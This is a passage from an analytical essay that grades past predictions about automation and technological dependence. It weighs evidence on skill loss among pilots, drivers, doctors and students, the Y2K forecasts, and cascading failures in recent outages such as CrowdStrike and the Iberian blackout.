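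Governments closed many of the beacons because satellites had made them seem unnecessary. The United States switched off Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters for navigation, in 2010, and Britain ended its version at the end of 2015. Each closure saved some money and slightly increased dependence on satellites. The British government has since planned to build a new system of the same type.

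### Going back

Some institutions have removed their computers and continued to function. By 2006 about nine in ten Dutch voters used voting machines. That October, the group "We do not trust voting computers" showed on television that it could replace a machine's chips within minutes. It also showed that radio signals from a machine could reveal some votes to a person standing several meters away. The government withdrew its approval of the machines in 2007 and decided the next year to return to paper. The Dutch still vote with a red pencil, and volunteers count the ballots by hand, though officials use software to add up the local totals.

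The US Navy's return to celestial navigation is a weaker example. Sailors using this method find their position by measuring the height of the sun and stars above the horizon. The Navy had cut back on teaching it because GPS was easier and far more accurate, but began to teach it again in the 2010s, partly out of concern that an enemy might jam or hack its electronic systems. The Navy kept GPS but restored an alternative, so losing the satellites would now do less harm.

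Austria went further with a different technology. It finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, but in November 1978 voters decided by 50.5 percent to 49.5 not to start it. The reactor has never run, and the country built a coal-fired power station nearby.

These cases show that Weizenbaum's second claim has only "partly happened". The Dutch could return to paper elections within about two years because plenty of people still knew how to run them and no other system depended on the voting machines. Neither is true of satellite timing, which engineers have built into networks whose users mostly don't know it is there. Weizenbaum's warning fits systems that many other systems rely on and whose predecessors are gone, but plenty of computers in ordinary institutions are not like that.

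Ellul anticipated cases in which people abandon an excellent method. He said they only appear to be choosing, because they have found the method less efficient from another point of view. He could explain the reversals the same way, by saying that paper ballots are the better technique for producing a result that losers will accept, and that the Navy improved its defenses. But if every reason for dropping a machine counts as efficiency, no decision could count against his claim that people have no choice, and the claim cannot be used to predict what they will do.

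Elsewhere Ellul goes further, writing that modern people care most about yield and that nothing can compete with technical means once somebody has specified a result. By that standard, the Dutch and the Austrians did what he thought people could not. The Dutch accepted slower counting to get a ballot that anyone can check, and the Austrians wrote off a finished power station because a narrow majority voted against it.

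The broader law still holds, since Austria and the Netherlands each refused one technique but went on using thousands of others, including electricity in Austria and computers in the Netherlands. Ellul allowed for this by exempting particular techniques, but most people who worry about machines have a particular one in mind.

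## Bainbridge and Carr, 1983 to 2014: skills lost to automation

The US Navy could go back to celestial navigation because some people still knew the method and had time to teach it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was concerned with workers who must take over from a machine with no time to relearn anything. Thirty years later the American writer Nicholas Carr extended her argument from control rooms to almost everyone who uses a computer. Researchers can hardly test Butler's or Ellul's claims by experiment, but they have tested both versions of Bainbridge's argument with pilots, students and programmers.

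### How automation removes practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers often thought of the human operator as unreliable and automated as much of the job as they could. The operator was left with the tasks the engineers could not automate, which usually meant watching the machine and taking over when it went wrong.

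Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when he has to take over. When an experienced operator raises the temperature of a process, he makes a few adjustments and it climbs smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects too much and sends it swinging around the target. By the time the expert takes over, something has also gone wrong with the plant, so the usual actions may not work, and he can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

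The operator also has to understand what is happening. People learn how a plant behaves by running it, and they recall that knowledge easily only if they use it often. They must know the plant's current state too. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act within seconds of an alarm has no time for this.

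People also cannot monitor a machine reliably. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge doubted that making operators keep a log helps, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

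Bainbridge expected the loss of skills to get worse, because the operators of the first automated plants had once run them by hand and their successors would never have done so. She proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Training should also teach general ways of solving problems, since a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

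Bainbridge therefore predicted, without giving a date, that people who mostly watch a machine will lose their skill and handle emergencies badly if they don't get enough practice.

### Carr's wider version

In *All Can Be Lost*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Carr (2013) applied Bainbridge's argument to doctors, accountants, architects and drivers. He expanded the essay into a book, *The Glass Cage*, the next year. The book opens with a January 2013 notice in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

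Carr added that software can keep beginners from learning a skill in the first place. His best evidence is an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen, who had two groups solve a puzzle about ferrying five yellow and five blue balls across a river. One group's software highlighted the allowed moves, and the other's gave no help. The group with help was faster at first, but the other group soon made fewer mistakes. When both groups tried the puzzle again eight months later, those who had originally worked without help finished almost twice as fast.

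His other examples are weaker. Accountants at a firm with simple auditing software understood business risks better than those at two firms whose software suggested the risks for them, but the firms may have hired and trained people differently. On the Arctic island of Igloolik, the anthropologist Claudio Aporta found that satellite navigation had weakened Inuit hunters' ability to find their way. Carr also mentions reports of serious hunting accidents there, but gives no figures to show whether accidents had become more common.

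Publishers Weekly, reviewing *The Glass Cage*, found Carr's insights nuanced except when he turned to the dangers of technology, where he tended towards hyperbole. In the essay he writes that people are "living our lives inside glass cockpits" and worries about what will become of human talent in general. This claim is much broader than Bainbridge's and closer to Forster's picture of enfeebled people, though Carr was concerned with know-how rather than muscles.

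### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Airline pilots are a good test case because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers watching an autopilot. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a Boeing 747 simulator at a NASA research center. Each flew an arrival, a landing approach and an abandoned landing, with various systems switched off. A second pilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

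The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. During the arrival, with the autopilot and the steering guidance on their displays switched off, they left their course on 1 of 48 occasions and missed their altitude on 5. With full automation, the figures were 0 and 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced flying without these aids.

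The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults. The researchers made them navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer and later gave them false instrument readings without warning.

| Task | Pilots who made a serious error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 |
| Set the final course to the runway | 4 |
| Recognize the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
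| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 |
| Avoid a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 |

All 16 pilots noticed that the altimeter was behaving oddly. But five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude.

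Every two minutes or so, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds were on something other than the flight 20 percent of the time under full automation, compared with 7 percent when they flew with the least help. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering could account for

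0.56² ≈ 0.31,

or about 30 percent of the differences between pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to navigate themselves. With 16 people the estimate is rough, and pilots who navigate poorly might simply be more inclined to daydream.

This looks like lost skill, because all the pilots had learned to navigate by beacons and none still practiced it. But nobody had tested them before they moved to automated aircraft, so some may never have been good at it. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, tested pilots once they had trained to proficiency and again after four months without flying. They kept most of their hand control but forgot procedures.

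Casner and colleagues did not test whether more practice would restore the skills. Pilots who said their airline had them practice with puzzling instruments did no better than other pilots, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few faults.

In a larger experiment, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found more reason to worry about hand control. They had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues had counted only large errors, so both results could be right. Fine control fades without practice, as Bainbridge predicted, but usually not enough to endanger a flight.

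### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris passed through ice crystals high over the Atlantic. The crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The captain was on his rest break. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and slowed until it stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. He needed to push the nose down, but he mostly kept pulling it up. The aircraft fell into the sea within minutes, killing all 228 people on board.

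The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. Carr saw the crash as a prime example of pilots relying too heavily on automation.

It is better evidence of skills never learned. The copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small. They had practiced approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. Bainbridge's argument covers this case too, because she warned about later generations who would never have done the work by hand.

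Poor design also contributed. Below 60 knots, the aircraft's computers treated their measurements as invalid and silenced the stall warning, so it stopped and started while the aircraft was still stalled. The steering guidance also came back on and for a time indicated that the nose should be higher. Even a well-practiced pilot might have doubted the stall warning.

The dispute over blame for the 2009 crash went on for 17 years. According to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), the official investigators had concentrated on the pilots' actions, and a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter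 in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The trade magazine Airways writes that the court considered icing and inadequate pilot training known risks that the companies should have addressed sooner. Both companies are appealing, and Airbus (2026) objects that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019. The ruling supports the view that the copilots lacked training more than ability, though it doesn't settle what they were thinking.

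Casner's pilots faced the same kind of failure, with every airspeed reading wrong, and 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning. They had far more experience than the Air France copilot, who had flown about 2,900 hours, and because they were in a simulator, they had reason to expect trouble. Even so, half of them set off the warning at least four times before getting the aircraft under control.

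Carr's other main example is the crash of a commuter aircraft near Buffalo in February 2009, which killed 50 people. The captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. But he had failed several flight tests, so he may never have been good at handling such emergencies. Four weeks earlier, another American crew had lost both engines of a highly automated Airbus to a flock of geese and landed it on the Hudson River, saving all 155 people. Anyone who studies only crashes misses the emergencies that crews handle well, including earlier flights on which ice had blocked the same sensors.

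Airlines have since applied part of Bainbridge's remedy. American rules that took effect in 2019 require pilots to practice full stalls in a simulator, as well as flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

### Finding the way

Far more people use satellite navigation than autopilots, and most of them never practice without it. Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had 66 people walk six routes in a Japanese city. Some had a satellite navigation device, some had a paper map, and the rest had first walked the route with a guide. People with the device walked farther and stopped more often than the other two groups, and afterwards they drew less accurate sketch maps than the guided group. They had failed to learn the streets properly rather than forgotten them.

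Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) looked for lasting loss by testing 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used satellite navigation most over their lives had the worst spatial memory. The heavy users did not describe themselves as having a poor sense of direction, which suggests that this was not why they used it more. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, spatial memory had declined most in those who had used navigation most in the meantime. This may be real skill loss, but 13 people are too few to be sure, and nobody checked whether a few months of driving without the device would have reversed it.

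### Doctors who had worked with AI

A Polish study published in August 2025 attracted wide attention as the first sign that AI might make experienced doctors worse at their work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined records from four centers that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots during the examination, but they used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

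Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they did so in 22.4 percent (145 of 648). If this six-point drop reflects the doctors' skill, they missed adenomas in about one patient in 17. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop.

But the doctors may not have lost any skill. The centers did not randomly choose when to introduce AI, and something else may have changed that winter. They carried out 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI arrived and 1,382 in the three months after, with or without AI, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, below the rate before the system arrived. If AI helps at all, the later patients probably had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time to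 look.

Three months is also a very short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may still have had the skill but searched less actively without AI because they had grown used to waiting for its marks on the screen. Testing them again after a few weeks without AI would help separate the two explanations, but the study did not do this. The result justifies a randomized trial, but it is not strong enough evidence to tell patients that AI has harmed their doctors.

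### Students and programmers

Experiments with learners have given clearer results, because researchers can randomly assign who gets help. In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI tutoring on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. During four mathematics sessions, some students practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that drew on their teachers' notes and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only their books and notes. Then everyone took an exam without help.

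| Group | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. They learned less mathematics without realizing it, though they didn't lose any they already knew. The exam came right after practice, so it doesn't show whether they caught up later. The version with hints did no measurable harm, so the damage came from how students used AI, not from AI itself.

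A 2026 experiment found much the same among working programmers. In a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code.

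Here too, people failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they had, and the quiz tested them minutes after a single short task. A programmer who uses the library every day for a year may learn it anyway. But people need to be able to find errors to check code written by AI, and without that skill they would be in the position of Bainbridge's operators, who monitored machines they no longer knew how to run.

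### Calculators and safer flights

Parents and teachers had the same worry about calculators in the 1970s. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons did as well or better at paper-and-pencil arithmetic. The exception was fourth grade, where prolonged use seemed to hold back average students. Ellington (2003) combined 54 later studies and found that calculators did not hinder students' mathematical skills, even when students were tested without calculators.

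These results fit the Turkish experiment better than they first appear to. Most of the students with calculators were still taught to do arithmetic by hand, and they had to work out for themselves which calculation a problem required. An ordinary chatbot can do that step too, so it takes away more of the practice. The calculator results are reassuring about tools that schools introduce with some care, but they don't show what happens when a student can hand over the entire task.

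Flying has also become much safer as aircraft have become more automated. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) put the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 and 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, about 39 times lower. Better engines, radar and training account for part of this improvement, but any harm from deskilling must have been small compared with the gains.

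Both trends can be true at once:

crashes = emergencies × share of emergencies that crews mishandle

Carr could concede that autopilots had made flying safer and still be right about pilots' skills, because automation can prevent more crashes than the loss of skill causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pilots once faced 100 emergencies per million flights and mishandled 2 percent of them, which led to two crashes. If automation cuts the emergencies to 10 but lack of practice raises the share mishandled to 10 percent, there is one crash. The number of crashes halves even though pilots are five times as likely to mishandle an emergency.

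In a reply to Carr's essay, The New Atlantis suggested that airlines might do better to improve the machines than to keep people in practice. Carr had already answered that every machine eventually fails or meets a situation its designers did not foresee. For airliners, the best answer so far has been to do both. A better autopilot makes emergencies rarer, and an hour in a simulator costs little compared with an aircraft. The case for practice is weaker for devices such as pocket calculators, whose failure does little harm and rarely requires anyone to take over quickly.

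### The grades

Individual skill loss has happened. Long-haul pilots fly less precisely by hand, and the Boeing pilots had trouble with navigation they had once learned. Bainbridge deserves only modest credit for predicting this, because it was already common knowledge that people forget skills they don't use. Carr added that software can stop beginners from learning. This has also happened, and the evidence for it is better because it comes from randomized experiments. There is very little evidence on whether practice restores lost skills, since hardly anyone has retrained the same people and tested them again.

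*Failure in emergencies* has also happened. Bainbridge deserves more credit here for explaining in 1983 why a crew might be least capable when the automation hands over control. The Air France crash followed that pattern closely. She did not say how often such failures would occur, and in aviation they have been rare.

*General mental decline* is "not yet testable", because Carr gave no deadline and never said how to measure it. The evidence so far is mixed but mostly against him. In the OECD's 2023 survey of adult skills, average literacy had risen over the previous decade only in Finland and Denmark and had stagnated or fallen in the other countries, which seems to support him. But Finland and Denmark are among the most computerized societies, and numeracy had risen in eight countries even though nearly every adult there carries a calculator. Benge and Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies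 of more than 400,000 middle-aged and older people and found that those who used digital technology had less than half the odds of cognitive impairment. This does not prove that computers protect the mind, since people with failing memories may stop using them, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if using computers wore the mind down.

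## The year 2000 bug and later outages: predictions of collapse

Bainbridge asked whether people who watch an automatic system can take over when it fails. In the late 1990s, many people feared that automatic systems across much of the world would fail on the night the date changed to 2000, and that people would have to take over from them all at once.

To save storage space, programmers in the 1960s had written years as two digits, and the habit persisted. In 1992 a class for four-year-olds in the American town of Winona invited Mary Bandar, aged 104, to join. She was born in 1888, and a computer had worked out her age as

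92 − 88 = 4.

Thomas, who tells this story in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), ran the year 2000 services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he knew the problem well but also had a professional stake in it. From 1 January 2000, the same mistake could affect almost any calculation that ran from one century into the next. Programmers could usually correct a single program easily, but the fault, known as "Y2K", alarmed people because so many programs had it and would reach the date together.

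### The forecasts

Edward Yourdon, a respected writer on software engineering, and his daughter Jennifer published *Time Bomb 2000* in 1998. According to Sauve's review, *Time Bomb 2000, Edward Yourdon and Jennifer Yourdon*, they went through twelve areas of life, such as jobs, food, banking and telephones, and estimated the chances of disruptions lasting a day, a month or a year. The table of contents on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site also lists advice on ten-year failures. But Sauve took their main message to be that nobody knew what would happen, so it was better to prepare too much than too little.

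eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* recalls the reasoning that the book made popular. All systems were connected, and one might have a 10 percent chance of failing and another 15 percent. If the two fail independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 0.235,

or about 24 percent. With fifty systems at 10 percent each, it is more than 99 percent. But this is only the chance that something will fail, and in a large country something fails every day. Society collapses only if one failure brings down the rest, and that needs a separate argument.

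Yourdon made bolder predictions outside the book. In March 1998 he wrote that New York, Chicago, Atlanta and a dozen other cities were "going to resemble Beirut in January 2000" and that the American government as people knew it would fail on January 1, 2000. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, who expected only minor disruptions, quotes the passage and adds that Yourdon softened his view in October 1999.

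Gary North, who published a financial newsletter, predicted a general breakdown. In *Y2K scenario*, he expected bank runs in 1999, a crash of the world's banks in 2000 and a drastic cut in air travel. He expected most of his readers to lose their jobs by 2001, except for repairmen in small towns. He thought repairing the banks' computers would not help, because any bank that had not fixed its dates would pass bad data to those that had. He worried most about losing electricity. He claimed that any city would become unlivable after 30 days without power, and he could not see how anyone would restart a dead grid when every region needed power from its neighbors to begin. In a January 1999 post reproduced in Shay (1999), *On This Day Pre-Y2K*, he compared the damage from a grid failure to that of a nuclear war.

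Some people with more conventional jobs were worried too, including Edward Yardeni, chief economist at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell. In *Y2K Book*, Yardeni (1998) called the bug "a very serious threat to the US economy". According to AVweb's *Why the Millennium Bug Won’t Bite*, he put the chance of a deep global recession at 70 percent.

Official warnings were milder, and they softened over time. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) says that in June 1998 Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's special committee on the problem, did not know whether to expect a bump in the road or a worldwide recession. By March 1999 his committee expected only a bump in the United States, with the worst effects abroad. It was particularly concerned about Russia's nuclear power stations and missiles, according to the summary of its report in Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of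 the Year 2000 Problem*.

### What failed in January 2000

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) describes hundreds of reported computer problems. People quickly corrected most of them, and none caused serious disruption. Medicare paid some bills late, credit card companies charged some customers twice, and several places had trouble with emergency calls. Thomas lists many more, including a pumping station whose shutdown cut off oil supplies to Istanbul. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a rental recorded as lasting a hundred years.

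The worst failure on his list was in Britain, where a computer system in nine hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. Laboratories used those ages to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The hospitals did not discover the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

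Other failures certainly went unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had told the official international center that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some in many of those countries. But organizations can conceal only small failures, and a government cannot hide the fact that its banks have closed or its cities have no power.

What Yourdon forecast for American cities and the federal government therefore "did not happen". In *Ed Yourdon's Jan 1, 2000 Assessment of Y2K*, Yourdon (2000) reported from New Mexico that morning that his lights and telephone worked. He thought programmers might have fixed the problem, or he and others might have exaggerated it, and he warned that more faults could still appear. *Time Bomb 2000* is hard to grade. None of its year-long disruptions occurred, but the book gave estimates of chances, which are difficult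 to refute with a single outcome, and advice, which is neither true nor false.

The bank runs, banking crash and cut in air travel that North predicted also did not happen, and neither did the recession that Yardeni predicted. The world economy grew strongly in 2000. The United States had a recession in 2001, but it followed the collapse of technology shares. The bug may have contributed in a way Yardeni had not predicted, since companies that had bought new computers before 2000 did not need more for a while.

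The Senate committee's forecast was right for the United States but overestimated the disruption in the rest of the world, and the committee admits that it was surprised to find so little there. The Pentagon made the same mistake. In *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre suggests that its analysts had assumed other countries used computers the way American businesses did.

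### Did the repairs prevent a collapse?

Americans spent about $100 billion on the year 2000 bug, according to the US Commerce Department. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that the evidence for them is thin. John Koskinen, who coordinated the work for the White House, said in USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the quiet New Year showed the repairs had succeeded. In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier (2000) compared the spending to fire insurance.

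If the warnings about the year 2000 bug were right, they were self-defeating. Nobody disputes that people acted because of them, but it is harder to know what would have happened if people had done nothing.

Engineers had tested systems for the bug by setting their clocks forward. When a Swedish nuclear plant did this in 1998, its computers could not recognize the date, and they shut the reactor down. At a Chrysler car factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. The British defense ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Thomas describes all of these tests, which prove that the faults were real and that some were dangerous.

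They do not show how common such faults were. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its machinery. About 83 of them used dates in some way, and 4 percent of those had a fault:

83 × 0.04 ≈ 3.

Kraft found three faults in 832 controllers. Each would have forced it to stop a production line, so it had good reason to look, but three were too few to suggest a general breakdown. Estimates for chips built into other equipment fell even further. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 percent to fail. A year later, after more testing, they expected 0.001 percent. This lowered the expected number of failures among the world's roughly seven billion such systems from at least 140 million to about 70,000.

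The clearest evidence that a warning could prevent damage came from a related fault three years before 2000. On 31 December 1996, the computers at an aluminum plant could not handle the 366th day of a leap year, and they shut the plant down and damaged its equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the accident in time and took over by hand. Because the two plants had the same fault and only one had a warning, they come close to a controlled experiment, which nobody could run on two whole economies.

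In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) points out that Italy's official body for the year 2000 problem first met in February 1999 and that much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious trouble. Most of America's 23 million small businesses seem to have managed by repairing things when they broke. He adds that if old programs were the danger, countries with the oldest computers should have suffered most.

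He also thinks the evidence was available by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, as companies began financial years that ended in 2000, and nearly all the rest in 2000 itself. On that estimate, 2000 would bring about twice as many failures as 1999, and since no critical system had failed in 1999, none would be expected to fail in 2000. This inference is a little too hasty, because many of the systems that got through 1999 had already been repaired and so could not show what unrepaired ones would do.

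Defenders of the spending reply that the latecomers did more than they appeared to. They could buy cheap repair tools that others had paid to develop, and international suppliers had already corrected much of their software. Some set their clocks back. Thomas quotes an estimate that Italy spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, about half the United States' $195. But those figures leave out earlier years, when Americans did much of their work and Italians did little. Dividing the whole $100 billion by America's 172 million lines gives about $580 per line, or six times Italy's figure for 1999.

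Italy's experience is therefore strong evidence that a country could spend far less than the United States and avoid disaster. It does not show what would have happened if every country had ignored the problem, because Italy benefited from repairs made elsewhere. The test results prove that repairs prevented particular failures, perhaps including some deadly ones, but not that those failures would together have caused a collapse.

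It would be a mistake to dismiss the repairs as waste on this evidence.

Quiggin's alternative, fixing things when they fail, works only if somebody notices the failure, and in the British hospitals nobody did for months. He is more convincing about why so few people argued for it. A manager who recommended waiting would save some money if it turned out well, but would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if it did not. A manager who paid for repairs could always credit them for a quiet New Year.

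The repairs do not excuse North's failed prediction, because he had said they would not work. He expected one unprepared bank to corrupt the others. Many organizations were unprepared, but the banks kept operating.

### Three recent outages

Forster's story ends with a vast system breaking down and nobody able to repair it. Too little failed in January 2000 to test that prediction. Three more recent outages are better tests.

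| | CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024 | Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | Amazon Web Services failure, 19–20 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A faulty update to security software crashed Windows computers | Rising voltage made power plants disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher still | A timing fault in automatic software erased the network address of a database that other services needed |
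| Reach | About 8.5 million computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate | Almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal | Users of apps, banks and games in more than 60 countries that relied on Amazon's Virginia data centers |
| Duration | CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes; repairs took days | Up to about 16 hours | About 15 hours |
| Deaths or losses | No confirmed deaths; $5.4 billion for large American companies, by the insurer Parametrix's estimate | At least seven deaths in Spain, according to press reports; €1.6 billion, by Spanish employers' estimate | No confirmed deaths; insured losses of $38 million to $581 million, by the risk analysts CyberCube's estimate |
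| How service returned | Staff restarted many of the computers one at a time and deleted the faulty file | Engineers restarted the grid with hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco | Engineers restored the address by hand and limited new requests while other services recovered |

The Iberian blackout showed how a dead grid can be restarted, which North had asked about. Some power stations, often hydroelectric ones, can start without outside electricity, using batteries or a small diesel generator. Engineers use each one to power a small area, add more plants and customers a few at a time, and then join the areas together. Spain and Portugal had most of their power back by the next morning.

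Hurricane Maria had already provided a test of North's claim about 30 days. It destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and a month later roughly four in five customers still had no electricity. The last of them waited nearly a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the six months after the storm, though not all were due to lack of power. San Juan met North's condition but did not become unlivable, so the grade for "every city" is "did not happen". However, San Juan had help that North's cities would not have had, since ships and aircraft brought fuel, generators and repair crews from places that still had power.

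### Why failures spread, and why they stop

The American sociologist Charles Perrow offered the best-known explanation of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by their interactive complexity, meaning whether their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody expects, and by how tightly those parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with no slack and few substitutes. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, the class can meet next week. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

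Perrow called serious accidents in systems of the second kind "normal", meaning unavoidable in the long run, however rare. Two small faults combine in a way that operators have never seen, and the trouble spreads before the operators can understand it. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

A simple calculation, which is not Perrow's, shows why coupling matters so much. Suppose each failure causes *R* further failures on average. If *R* is below 1, a single failure leads to a total of

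1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R).

If each failure causes an average of *R* further failures, one initial failure leads to an average total of two, including the first, when *R* is 0.5, and ten when *R* is 0.9. When *R* is 1 or above, the average total is limited only by the number of things left to break. People who predict collapse assume, usually without saying so, that *R* is at least 1 for society as a whole.

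In Spain it was above 1 for a few moments. Each power plant that disconnected to protect its equipment made the voltage worse for the others, and the grid went from its first large losses to total failure in less than half a minute. The Amazon outage fits Perrow's account too. Engineers restored the database's address in under three hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's rented computers had a backlog too large to clear, and they had no established procedure for that situation. The CrowdStrike outage fits less well, because one faulty file broke millions of computers directly rather than through a chain of failures. CrowdStrike's software was a shared component of the kind that makes having a choice of providers less useful than it looks.

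Perrow's theory is hard to use for forecasting because nobody has found a good way to measure complexity or coupling before an accident. People can easily end up calling a system tightly coupled just because it failed. Other researchers found that well-trained crews ran aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which look complex and tightly coupled, for years with very few serious accidents. Thomas concluded that the systems people worried about before 2000 were less tightly coupled than feared.

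Cascading failures have stopped at the boundaries between separate systems. The links between Spain and France disconnected automatically, so nearly all of France kept power. CrowdStrike's update did not affect Apple computers, or the great majority of Windows machines, which did not use its software. Engineers also design some equipment to fail safely. Quiggin's example is railway crossing gates, which close when they lose power.

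People have also fallen back on older methods. During the CrowdStrike outage, some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand and hospitals went back to paper. In January 2000, many organizations had extra staff on duty or ran equipment manually, which the Senate committee thought may have prevented further failures. Bainbridge's concern about lost skills applies here, because a hospital can use paper records only while enough of its staff know how. Frequent small breakdowns may help preserve these skills. After the quiet New Year, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows passed on the suggestion that routine failures had forced people to build several layers of protection.

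Finally, somebody has always been able to repair the systems. CrowdStrike's fix was simple once technicians could get to a machine, but there were so many machines that repairing them all took days. A company that had dismissed its technicians would have waited longer.

### When the repair system fails too

Forster's Machine becomes impossible to save when the Mending Apparatus breaks. Something like this has happened to at least two companies.

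On 4 October 2021, a mistaken command during maintenance cut Facebook's data centers off from the internet and from each other. The engineers' own tools ran on the same network, so they could not fix the mistake remotely. Some had to travel to the data centers, where security measures slowed them down. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours. In July 2022 the Canadian telephone company Rogers lost its whole network, which served more than 12 million customers. Its staff relied on that network to reach the equipment and one another, and needed about 14 hours to identify the cause. Rogers sent some of them SIM cards from rival companies so they could communicate.

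Forster's claim that the means of repair can fail along with the system therefore counts as "partly happened". His ending remains "not yet testable", because other systems kept working during both outages. Rogers's competitors still had phone service, and Facebook's engineers could still drive to work.

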